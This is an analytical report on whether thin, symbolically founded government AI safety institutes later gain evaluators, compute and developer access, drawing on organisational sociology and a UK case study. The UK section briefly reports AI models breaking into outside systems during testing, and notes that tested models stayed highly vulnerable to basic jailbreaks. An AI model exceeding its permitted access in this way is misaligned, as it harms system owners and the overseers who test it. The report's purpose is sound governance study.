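# Do AI safety institutes created mainly in name later gain real technical capacity?

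## AI safety institutes, and what it means for one to exist mainly in name

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body meant to test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. Its main activity is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluators might check whether a model can help someone mount a cyber-attack, whether it can act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, or how easily users can get round its safeguards. Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but "AI safety institute" remains the common label.

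An AI safety institute is usually not a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three earliest, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, help develop standards and cooperate with counterparts abroad, and evaluation is part of all three. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that an institute without legal powers can discover a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. It may not even get access to the next model.

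### From Bletchley to an international network

The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government describes the institute as the world's first, but *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US announced its own institute a day earlier. Seven AI companies committed to let the British institute test their next models before release.

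Japan followed in February 2024. Around the same time, the European Union opened its AI Office, which does regulate, and Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. Canada and France also made announcements. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute.

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link these bodies by signing the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, and Germany and Italy had signed it but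 were not listed as members. Members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The testing was to include joint exercises, in which several institutes share one evaluation. The US was the first chair, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute.

A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Both leading members had also renamed their own institutes earlier that year. The ten members stayed the same, and in July 2026 they completed their first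 joint guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The network has since gained some diplomatic standing. Nine governments, four of them network members, and nine companies recognised its role in making evaluations comparable when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November 2026.

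### Symbolic adoption, thin institutes and decoupling

Symbolic adoption means creating an institution for the recognition it brings, without giving it the means to do its stated work. A thin institute has few technical staff, little compute (the computing power used to run models and tests) and no regular access to developers' models. Decoupling, a term from the study of organisations, is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does, as when a testing division on the organisation chart does no testing.

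Thinness, symbolic adoption and decoupling are related but not interchangeable. An outsider can, with some effort, check whether an institute is thin on a given date. Symbolic adoption is harder to check because it includes a claim about motive, and governments do not say when they have founded an institute for show. Decoupling includes a claim about duration, so a six-month-old institute with a handful of staff is thin but not necessarily decoupled, because it may simply be new.

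An institute's mandate also matters. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Japan's institute had said it would not conduct research and development, and planned to draw on evaluations by partners abroad. If an institute never committed to testing frontier models, its failure to test them is not decoupling, though the institute may well have little technical capacity.

There is some reason to think that countries' AI safety institutions are commonly more developed than their technical capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, and weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Because the report assessed countries rather than institutes, it is background and not a finding about any particular institute.

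### Why a government might found an institute without equipping it

Governments can announce an institute in time for a summit more easily than they can build a laboratory. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a day of each other at Bletchley, and Araujo and colleagues observe that various countries had news about institutes at both of the first two summits. The Seoul Declaration added mild encouragement. In the text published by the UK government, leaders backed efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions", wording so loose that almost any public body with an interest in AI could qualify.

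Membership in the network is a second attraction. The mission statement describes all members, both "institutes and government mandated offices", as technical organisations. Three of the ten founding members, Australia, Kenya and South Korea, were not among the seven jurisdictions that Araujo and colleagues had listed a month earlier. That list used information only up to about August 2024, so it may have missed recent developments. Still, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2025 overview by Kore and Dhawan, has a separate category for network members without a formal institute. It also reports a concern that poorer countries' institutes could become token members if they lack money and skills.

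Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the two leading institutes by default share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute, but withhold access to unreleased models. The paper does not document what the network does in practice. If the network works similarly, membership can help an institute with little technical capacity learn methods, but will not give it access to developers' unreleased models.

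CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that the UK and the US built new institutions while the EU and Singapore repurposed existing ones. Designating an existing body costs very little, but it is ambiguous evidence of whether an institute exists mainly in name, because the body may already employ good researchers. If it does, it will have more capacity in its first year than a new office would.

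The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a general explanation of such copying in 1983. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it, organisations come to resemble one another through rules and dependence, imitation under uncertainty, and shared professional norms. Imitation seems to fit the institutes best, because governments faced an unfamiliar technology and had one visible model to copy. Araujo and colleagues say the institutes may be the first institutional model of AI governance that different governments adopted in similar form, but they leave the reasons aside, so this explanation is a conjecture.

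Empty institutes are not inevitable. Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and did not decide to create an institute until June 2026, so a government could resist pressure from a summit for two years. An institute can also lack capacity for reasons outside its government's control. Kore and Dhawan report that companies pay far more than institutes can, and Thurnherr notes that the UK and the US have more direct access to information because frontier companies are in their jurisdictions. A government elsewhere could fund staff and computers and still have to wait for access to a model to test.

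### Technical capacity and the evidence for it

Technical capacity means having evaluators, compute and developer access. Evaluators are staff who can design and run tests on AI models, which excludes policy advisers, event organisers and most directors. The best public evidence that an institute has evaluators is a named employee with a technical record. Araujo and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, at the American institute and Geoffrey Irving at the British one. Names on a published evaluation also count if the report states what each person did.

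The evidence that an institute has compute is an allocation, such as hours on a public supercomputer, a cloud contract or a hardware purchase. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for acknowledgements of computing support and descriptions of where, and by whom, models were run. They also asked whether a provider could withdraw the resource, which distinguishes budgeted compute from free credits. The amount an evaluator needs varies enormously. One medical-imaging study in their sample ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, and the African hospitals that supplied its scans lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation, not the hardware. When evaluators test a company's model over the internet, the company does most of the computing.

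Developer access is a company's permission to test its models, above all before release. A signed agreement is good evidence of it, and so is a developer's own statement that an institute tested a particular model. An evaluator with access may only be able to send questions and read answers, or may also see the model's internal workings. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluators that Adan and colleagues use as a yardstick, sets minimum requirements of open-ended querying, enough compute for repeated tests, and enough time. Companies still decide what access to give. Even in the Paris Declaration, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

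A published test that the institute ran itself is stronger evidence than any of these alone, because running one takes people, computing and a model. It does not show whether the institute had special access, since the model may be one that anyone can download or buy. It therefore helps to know when the test took place relative to the model's release, and on what terms the institute obtained the model.

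Capacity in this sense does not guarantee independence. An institute could have all three parts and still hesitate to publish an unwelcome result. Wählisch explains that serious testing requires access to companies' proprietary models, and that harsh criticism of a company could put future access at risk.

### Reading the public record

Funding figures are the easiest evidence to find and probably the easiest to misread. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million until 2030 for Britain, $10 million for 2024/2025 for the US, and set-up sums for the EU and Singapore. Spread evenly over six years, the British sum is about £17 million a year, which is roughly twice the American figure rather than more than ten times. The set-up sums can't be converted into annual budgets without knowing what funding follows them. Araujo and colleagues took every funding figure except Canada's from a CFG post, so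 finding the same £100 million on CFG's website doesn't confirm it.

Hiring targets and job advertisements do not show how many people an institute employs, and institutes that compete with AI companies for staff have more trouble than most filling posts and keeping people. Even accurate staff totals can mislead, because they combine evaluators with everyone else. Kore and Dhawan mention joint appointments with universities, and a researcher with two employers can be counted twice.

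Plans can also make an institute look more capable than it is. By late 2024, all three of the earliest institutes had announced evaluation work, but only the British one had published much of it. The American institute's strategy document was detailed, but it listed the institute's aims.

Reports on joint testing exercises need the most careful reading because they carry every participant's name, whatever each one did. Annotating data, which means labelling a model's answers as safe or harmful, is skilled work, particularly in languages that the lead institutes do not speak. Designing test tasks is harder still, but neither task involves running a model. Adan and colleagues code these roles separately and do not treat credited authorship as evidence that an institute could conduct an evaluation alone. They also caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other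 participants', so "not documented" means only that the reports do not mention a role. The documents also do not show whether an institute that ran no models was unable to do so or had agreed to specialise.

The American institute's consortium of outside organisations began in 2024 with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, yet NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, from May 2026. Neither the membership figure nor the lack of records shows whether the consortium did any work. A lack of published results is stronger evidence of inactivity for some institutes than for others. A body testing for weapons-related capabilities has good reasons to keep results private. An institute whose main product is public guidance has fewer, and one founded for recognition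 would presumably want to publicise any test it managed to run, so several years without published results should count as some evidence that it has not run any.

### Two dates for each institute

Finding out whether institutes that exist mainly in name later gain capacity requires two dated observations of each, one at its founding and one as recent as the records allow, both covering evaluators, compute and developer access. The founding observation should be dated to the announcement or designation, since recognition starts then, whether or not anyone has been hired. A later change of name does not change that date. An institute can also move backwards. In Wählisch's American example, a new administration gave an existing institute a different mission. An institute that had money and researchers from the start had no gap between recognition and capacity to close, so it is useful mainly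 for comparison.

A single score would be a poor summary of these observations. Adan and colleagues did not score their own cases because numbers would imply more precision than qualitative evidence supports. For institutes, a total would also treat the three parts as substitutes, but twenty evaluators do not make up for having no model to test.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI safety institute, DE-AISI. In September, Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were still competing to host it, and the government had not settled its mandate or its relationship with other agencies. It is too early to call this symbolic adoption, because there is only a founding observation and no later one to compare it with.

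## How symbolic structures became real in other organisations

The idea that an organisation can have a structure without doing the work the structure implies goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). The article set out to explain why modern societies have so many formal organisations, with so many departments, job titles and programmes. The usual explanation was that such structures spread because they coordinate complicated work efficiently. But researchers who had looked inside organisations kept finding staff who broke the rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything. If formal structures often fail to coordinate the work, efficiency can't be the only reason for having them.

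### Why organisations adopt structures and keep them away from the work

Meyer and Rowan argue instead that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion supply ideas about what a proper organisation should contain, and an organisation that follows them looks responsible. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work. A No Smoking sign helps protect a company from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Econometric forecasts that nobody reads or believes can still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts as evidence of prudence.

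Familiar structures are easy to copy because their names, purposes and job titles already exist. The AI safety institute became such a structure soon after the Bletchley summit. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a government would gain recognition from having an institute regardless of how well it worked, and might look careless without one.

Meyer and Rowan trace the separation of formal structures from daily work to two conflicts. General rules often fit particular cases badly, as when an official curriculum doesn't suit the pupils. Rules from different sources also contradict each other, so an organisation that tries to satisfy everyone ends up with incompatible parts. If managers enforced every rule and measured every result, they would mostly document their own failures. They avoid this by decoupling the structures from the work, which they leave to professionals and don't inspect closely.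 They also define goals as activities, such as treating patients rather than curing them, and avoid collecting data on results. An AI safety institute could do the same by counting meetings, agreements and published guides instead of models tested.

Meyer and Rowan think the other ways to handle the conflict all have serious drawbacks. An organisation can refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise reform. Promising reform amounts to admitting that the present arrangement is inadequate. This probably does less damage to a new institute than to an old one, since nobody expects a new institute to be finished. A strategy document describing future tests could plausibly sustain confidence in it for a year or two.

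Outsiders often help to preserve the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work. Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspecting it would imply distrust. People are more willing to evaluate what they do not control. In their example, the American federal government evaluated social programmes run by state and local authorities but usually not its own. On this reasoning, the ministry that founded an AI safety institute, and the foreign institutes that treat it as an equal, are unlikely to ask hard questions about its staff and computers. Auditors, opposition politicians and journalists have more reason to ask them.

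The article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, which Meyer and Rowan did not test. They expected more decoupling where outsiders could not easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school, a research unit or a government office is doing well. AI evaluation also seems hard to judge, because few people outside the field can tell a careful test of a model from a superficial one. How easily outsiders can judge a field's work may change over time, however. Meyer and Rowan argue that American schools once provided fairly specific training, judged by strict criteria, and drifted towards services that were harder to judge. A field could also move in the opposite direction, for example if evaluators agreed on what a competent test must include.

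Meyer and Rowan see loose coupling between formal structure and actual work as stable, so by default they would expect an institute created mainly in name to stay that way. But they also note that public displays of confidence commit the staff as well as the audience, and that committed staff try to make things work behind the scenes. This could upset the arrangement, though they treat it as a reason why decoupled organisations function tolerably well. Later researchers found cases in which such commitment, or pressure from a manager, closed the gap between structure and work.

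### A school and a government agency in which practice caught up

The best-known study of recoupling, the process by which practice comes to match formal structure, is set in a school, as were many of Meyer and Rowan's examples. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), by the sociologist Tim Hallett, draws on two years of ethnographic fieldwork inside an urban elementary school in the United States. Accountability was already an accepted ideal in American education, but the school's teachers had a great deal of autonomy in their classrooms until a new principal put accountability into practice and began monitoring them. The teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost the routines they had relied on to know what to expect and what counted as good work, and many came to see the dispute as a fight with the principal.

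In Hallett's study, the turmoil followed the recoupling and did not cause it. The recoupling began when a manager with formal authority over the people whose practice had to change chose to use it. Closing the gap between formal policy and practice can therefore cause a crisis, whereas people often expect a crisis to force an AI safety institute into becoming real. The conflict also helps explain why other managers leave such gaps alone. An institute whose new director insisted on testing models might upset officials who had valued it for diplomacy and companies that had welcomed it because it placed no demands on them.

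András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality*, also from 2010, is a case study of budgeting in a post-communist government agency, where hiring mattered more. The agency had formally adopted a budgeting policy, but its leaders kept allocating money in their own way. To keep up the appearance of following the policy, it needed people who could do the official calculations and produce the right documents, and some of those people believed in the policy. As the agency's staff and leadership changed, the policy's supporters gained influence, and the agency came to budget by the official rules. Vo, Culié and Mounoud (2016), in *Microfoundations of decoupling*, note that Tilcsik called the people who brought practice into line with the policy "the reformists". They group his study with others in which employees tried to fulfil a mandate that was meant to be purely symbolic.

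Tilcsik's study suggests that a convincing ritual can be hard to keep purely symbolic because it needs competent people to perform it. The same might be true of an AI safety institute. A government that wants its institute to look credible at international technical meetings needs to send someone who understands evaluations, and that person can probably also run them and may well want to. Sending diplomats or policy generalists instead would make it easier to keep the institute symbolic. The kind of person an institute hired first is therefore one clue to whether it will gain real technical capacity.

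Hallett and Hawbaker (2020), in *The Case for an Inhabited Institutionalism in Organizational Research*, warn against turning such cases into stories about determined individuals. They attribute change to processes larger than any one person, and want researchers to study social interaction and how an organisation's parts are coupled. This is a reasonable caution about Tilcsik's reformists. Belief in the budgeting policy mattered because believers worked alongside one another and came to hold influential posts, whereas a single believer among sceptics might have achieved nothing.

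### Staff who could not make a structure real

Vo and colleagues studied a company where something close to this happened. They criticise earlier research for describing the staff of symbolic units in only two ways. Some studies portrayed them as there for show. In one, university employees who were given recycling as an extra duty took little interest in it, and their programmes amounted to little more than blue bins scattered around campus. Other studies portrayed them as change agents who turned symbolic commitments into practice. Vo and colleagues suspected that the staff's working lives were more complicated.

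The company in the study was a multinational with 40,000 employees and 200 plants. In 2001 it made an acquisition that helped double its size, and it needed to convince financial analysts that it could manage the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, a then-fashionable practice of getting employees to record and share what they knew. The company officially made it a strategic priority in 2002. Top managers also wanted the programme to be cheap and to change little. They created about fourteen posts for knowledge managers, many part-time, and relied on two internal websites that employees mostly ignored. In 2006 they abolished the post of chief knowledge officer and stopped promoting the programme internally, but kept the websites and the knowledge managers.

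One researcher on the study by Vo and colleagues spent a day every two weeks with the knowledge management team from 2004 to 2008, then interviewed seven of its managers at length. The researchers sorted the managers by whether they saw themselves as change agents or props, and whether they followed instructions or improvised.

| Group | How they saw their role | How they worked | What happened |
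|---|---|---|---|
| Missionaries (2 people) | Change agents | Followed instructions, kept training and persuading colleagues | Felt trapped and quit |
| Opportunists (2) | Change agents | Improvised, treated colleagues as clients and advertised the website | Visits rose and their managers praised them |
| Escapees (2) | Props | Improvised ways to spend as little time as possible on the job | Frustrated, little done |
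| Servant (1) | Prop | Followed instructions without pressing anyone | Peace of mind, little changed |

If symbolic structures become real through their staff, the missionaries were the people who would have made that happen. One of them, called Alex in the study, had a nervous breakdown and was hospitalised. He complained that he had to promote a sharing system he had no power over, and he doubted that someone with three years in the company could direct experts who had been there for twenty-five. All seven missionaries reported stress. Over the four years of observation, knowledge management ended up as a façade.

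The study has only seven interviews, all from one team that the researcher knew well. But she interviewed the people most committed to knowledge management, which should have made success more likely and makes the failure more informative. The missionaries lacked the authority that reformers had in the school and the agency. Hallett's principal could monitor her teachers, and Tilcsik's reformists gained influence over budgets, but Alex could only make requests. An AI safety institute that hires a few excellent researchers and puts them under officials who control the money and the contacts with companies might lose them in the same way. If such researchers leave within a year or two, that is some evidence of decoupling, although higher pay at AI companies would produce the same pattern.

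### Doing the work without achieving its purpose

Visits to the opportunists' website increased, so the activity had become real. But Vo and colleagues found it unclear whether employees were really sharing knowledge, which was the intended result.

In their 2012 review, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't do what its policy describes, from means-ends decoupling, in which it does the work but the link between the work and its goal is weak or unknown. They think means-ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential. Growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to keep their promises, many of which concern activities whose effects are hard to trace.

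An AI safety institute would show policy-practice decoupling if it had a mandate to test models but did not test them. It would show means-ends decoupling if it ran tests that affected no decision by a developer, a regulator or a minister. In the second case, the institute could have full technical capacity and publish regularly while every company released its models on schedule with the safeguards it had already planned.

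According to Bromley and Powell, trying to monitor activities of this kind makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform, and diverts money and time from the organisation's core goals. An institute in this condition might therefore look busy, with new teams and testing frameworks every year, and someone who only counts its outputs could mistake this for growing influence.

It is hard to tell whether an institute's tests matter. The clearest evidence would be a developer stating that it changed a safeguard or delayed a release because of an institute's findings, or a regulator citing a test in a decision. The lack of such statements is weaker evidence, because companies and institutes often keep test results private. Some tests also have purposes that wouldn't show up in any immediate decision, such as working out how to measure a capability. It therefore seems best to ask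 first whether an institute has technical capacity, and to treat the use of its results as a separate question. An institute that starts testing has closed the policy-practice gap, even if a means-ends gap remains.

### Why looking capable might prevent an institute from becoming capable

Research on poor countries is more pessimistic. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews ask why decades of expensive reform have left many governments barely able to police, regulate or deliver services. They estimate that countries such as Haiti and Liberia, at their current pace, would need many decades to reach even India's level of capability. They partly blame isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of an organisation that works elsewhere, and the resemblance hides the fact that the copy does not work.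 They also blame premature load-bearing, in which reformers expect a new organisation to do more than it can, and so undermine the learning and political support it needs to improve.

Pritchett and his colleagues call this a capability trap. Funders and partners reward the organisation for having the right form, so it keeps its legitimacy without learning to do the work, and the people who might demand improvement have already accepted the form as progress. Meyer and Rowan made a similar argument, but took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are less effective overall. They also thought that acting in good faith might draw real effort from staff, whereas Pritchett and his colleagues think that having the right form replaces that effort.

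For AI safety institutes, this disagreement is about whether recognition increases or reduces the pressure to improve. Joining the international network might start growth if it leads ministers to ask what their institute can contribute, but it would prevent growth if ministers consider the job done once their country is on the list. Under the first account, we would expect changes such as a larger budget and technical job advertisements in the year or two after an institute joins, and under the second we would expect neither.

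The trap may apply less strongly to AI safety institutes, because Pritchett and his colleagues were writing about states that struggled with basic functions. Most of the governments in the network already run competent statistical offices, laboratories or cyber security agencies and could move people from them. The idea of premature load-bearing seems to apply more readily to the institutes. A new institute with a handful of staff could receive a mandate covering biological weapons, cyber-attacks, children's safety and international standards, and do a little work on each without learning to run a good evaluation.

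*Conditional Decoupling* (Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez, 2013) used statistical models on cross-national data from 1981 to 2004 to estimate whether countries' practices improved after they set up a national human rights institution, a government body meant to promote and protect human rights. These bodies spread to many countries in a way that resembles the spread of AI safety institutes. Protection of physical integrity, which includes freedom from torture and political killing, improved after countries set them up, but civil and political rights did not. So an institution that governments adopt partly by imitation can have real effects in one part of its mandate and none in another.

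Cole and Ramirez's result is a strong reason not to assume that all copied institutions are shams, but it doesn't show that institutions without real capacity later gained it. They measured how governments treated people, not the institutions' staff or budgets, and some of the institutions may have been well equipped from the beginning. Any study of this kind also has to separate an institution's effect from its founding government's intentions, since governments that intend to improve may be more likely to create one.

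### What single cases can tell us about AI safety institutes

The studies by Hallett, Tilcsik, and Vo and colleagues each follow one organisation, so they can show that a process is possible and in what order it unfolded, but not how often it happens. The published cases are probably not a fair sample, because a school thrown into turmoil makes a more interesting article than one where the rules continued to have no effect. Recoupling may therefore be rarer than the number of studies suggests.

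A more important difference is that the school and the government agency already did the work. Teachers were teaching and officials were allocating money, and recoupling meant that they began to follow the official rules. A thin AI safety institute has no existing testing to bring into line, so it must build that work from scratch. The comparison fits better where a government designated an existing research centre as its institute, because the researchers are already at work and the task is to redirect them.

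The agency could also adopt its own budgeting policy without anyone else's permission, but an institute needs companies' consent to test their unreleased models. None of the three cases has quite the same obstacle. The closest is that of the knowledge managers, who depended on experts they couldn't command, and their experience is not encouraging. Theories about staff and leadership should therefore be better at predicting whether an institute gets evaluators and compute than whether it gets access to developers' models.

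The ethnographers also had years of inside access, and so learned who believed in the official policy and who was only complying outwardly. Outsiders cannot see that from an institute's website, so their expectations have to be about things that leave a dated public record.

### Four expectations for thin institutes

An institute created mainly in name could gain capacity through its staff, its partners or a crisis, or it could fail to grow. Several of these causes can operate at once, so the order of events matters more than whether an institute eventually has some of each.

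An institute could grow through its staff, as Tilcsik's agency did. It hires someone with a technical record, perhaps mainly to look credible, and that person starts doing evaluations that nobody had required. The first visible sign would be small tests on models that anyone can download, since these need neither a large budget nor a company's consent. Requests for more staff and compute would follow, and developer access would come last, after the institute had shown that it could use it. This explanation would be wrong for an institute that made its first technical hires only after the government had decided to expand it, because that decision would then explain the growth. It would also count against the explanation if the technical staff left without building anything, or if outside contractors designed and ran the first evaluation.

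There is less evidence for growth through partners. None of the organisational studies documents it, and in the company that Vo and colleagues observed, the outside consultants supplied the idea and the reputation but not the capacity. It is still plausible for institutes, because newcomers can learn methods in the network's joint testing exercises. The first sign would be an institute taking on more of the technical work from one exercise to the next. It might translate prompts or label answers in one, run models itself in a later one, and then publish a test of its own. It would count against this expectation if an institute took the same supporting role every time or did no testing between exercises. Growth that began before the institute joined the network would need another explanation. Membership probably brings no access to unreleased models, so an institute that grew this way should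 have methods and evaluators well before it had access. If the partner were a company, access might come first.

A crisis could produce growth by making people inspect what they had previously taken on trust. After a serious incident involving an AI system, a parliamentary committee or an auditor might ask what the institute had tested, and an embarrassing answer could lead to money, staff or legal powers. This expectation follows from Meyer and Rowan's argument about inspection rather than from an observed case, since the turmoil in Hallett's school resulted from recoupling rather than causing it. If the expectation is right, public criticism of the institute's abilities should come soon after the incident, and within months the government should provide new resources and link them to the incident. Growth that began before the incident would count against the expectation, as would a response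 that was only symbolic, such as a new name, committee or declaration. A crisis that affects every country at the same time is a poor test because it cannot explain why one institute grew and another did not, unless the pressure was much greater in one of the countries.

The remaining possibility is that the institute doesn't grow, as Meyer and Rowan's default and the capability trap both predict. Early on, it would regularly gain recognition through memberships, agreements and conference appearances, but its technical staff would not grow and it would publish no tests of its own. It might also replace its strategies before anyone had carried them out. One published test that the institute designed and ran itself would weaken this prediction, and a second done without a partner's help would largely refute it.

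No growth is the hardest of the four to confirm, because slow growth looks the same at first. Knowledge management was a façade six years after the company adopted it, while Hallett observed recoupling and its consequences within two years. The earliest AI safety institutes were only about three years old in late 2026, and several others were younger. An institute with no technical capacity after three years may be decoupled, or may not yet have hired the person who will change it. The evidence of decoupling is stronger if the institute had money for technical posts but left them empty, or had technical staff and lost them.

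## United Kingdom: an institute funded and staffed from the start

Britain's AI Security Institute had money, recruits and companies' permission to test their models at or close to its founding, so it was never an institute mainly in name. It serves as the comparison case for institutes that started with less. Despite its money and staff, it lost access to a model in September 2026.

### From a meeting in Downing Street to an institute

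In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that the pace of development surprised even them. According to a Russian-language profile of the institute, ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), they also agreed to let a government team test their newest models before release. The taskforce that became the institute already existed on paper, since the government had announced it in April, but the companies agreed to the testing about six months before the institute was created.

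Britain gained access almost at the start because its prime minister asked three chief executives for it in person while inviting them to the world's first AI safety summit. Few other governments could count on repeating this, and an institute that grows through its staff would gain access last.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's 2023 founding document, the UK government also argued that the state should do this work because companies' own safety research had no common standard and only governments could test for national security risks, which requires very sensitive knowledge. This may help explain why companies agreed, since a company can't easily find out whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon without people who know what such a weapon requires, and many of those people work for governments.

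### How much money the institute has

The £100 million that the government committed in 2023 comes to about £17 million a year if spread evenly until 2030, and the institute almost certainly now spends more than that. The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. For 100 people, £17 million is £170,000 each, which would have to cover their salaries, their computing, all other staff and an office in San Francisco. Either the government spent the original sum faster than planned or it added more.

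In October 2026, ahead of the annual budget, ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (24 October). The article gives no period for the money, so the sum can't be turned into an annual budget. Adding it to the first £100 million gives £220 million, but this total is unreliable because it leaves out any funding the government provided between the two announcements. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is a separate body.

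The increase came two days after governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. It also followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. The crisis seems to have produced resources, as one of the four expectations for thin institutes predicts, but this institute was already testing models. The increase is therefore not evidence that a crisis can give technical capacity to an institute that lacks it.

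A Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, September 2026). News agencies also describe it as the best funded. This is probably right, but the spokesperson gave no figures for other countries.

### Recruiting specialists into a government department

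Six months after the Bletchley summit, the institute had a team of over 30 in London, according to a government press release (Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, *Government's trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors in San Francisco*, 20 May 2024). That figure seems to include all staff, while the current one on the AI Security Institute's website counts only technical staff, so the number of evaluators has probably more than tripled.

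The institute is a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its recruitment page describes a "unique structure" that lets it operate like a startup. The page also promises researchers substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford as former employers of senior staff. It gives no figure for the computing resources, which leaves compute as the least documented part of the institute's capacity.

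The government also used a San Francisco office to recruit, an unusual step for a domestic agency. It announced the office in May 2024, partly to hire from the Bay Area, where many AI researchers live, and planned to start with a technical team under a research director.

Evaluators at the institute also seem to have a direct route to ministers. While serving as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer when he was prime minister, The Star reported in May 2026. The knowledge managers studied by Vo and colleagues lacked this kind of authority. The institute has still lost staff, including Geoffrey Irving, whom Araujo and colleagues cited in 2024 as evidence of its technical strength. He was no longer its chief scientist by October 2026, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Such a departure might end testing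 at an institute with three technical staff, but one with more than 100 can continue the work.

### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

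Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. A list of excluded subjects casts some doubt on that, but he seems to have been mostly right about the testing. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the name change, still covered model autonomy and political persuasion alongside cyber-attacks and biology. The new name doesn't seem to have been a substitute for action or a sign that the government had lost interest.

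### What the institute does with its capacity

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of five models that were already public. Several models completed simple cyber security challenges but struggled with harder ones. All of them remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The institute then published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, both conducted jointly with its American counterpart.

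The institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, according to ПульсХаб, and more than 30 by that December, MLex reported in *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told MPs "over 30" on 28 April 2026, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute tested at least one more model that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the figure is best read as a minimum that officials don't update often.

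In the trends report's cyber evaluations, for example, evaluators have each model attempt tasks without human direction and record how often it succeeds. The tasks range from ones an apprentice could manage to ones that require up to ten years of experience. Because the evaluators have tested models for two years, they can compare generations. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 10% to about half in that time, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

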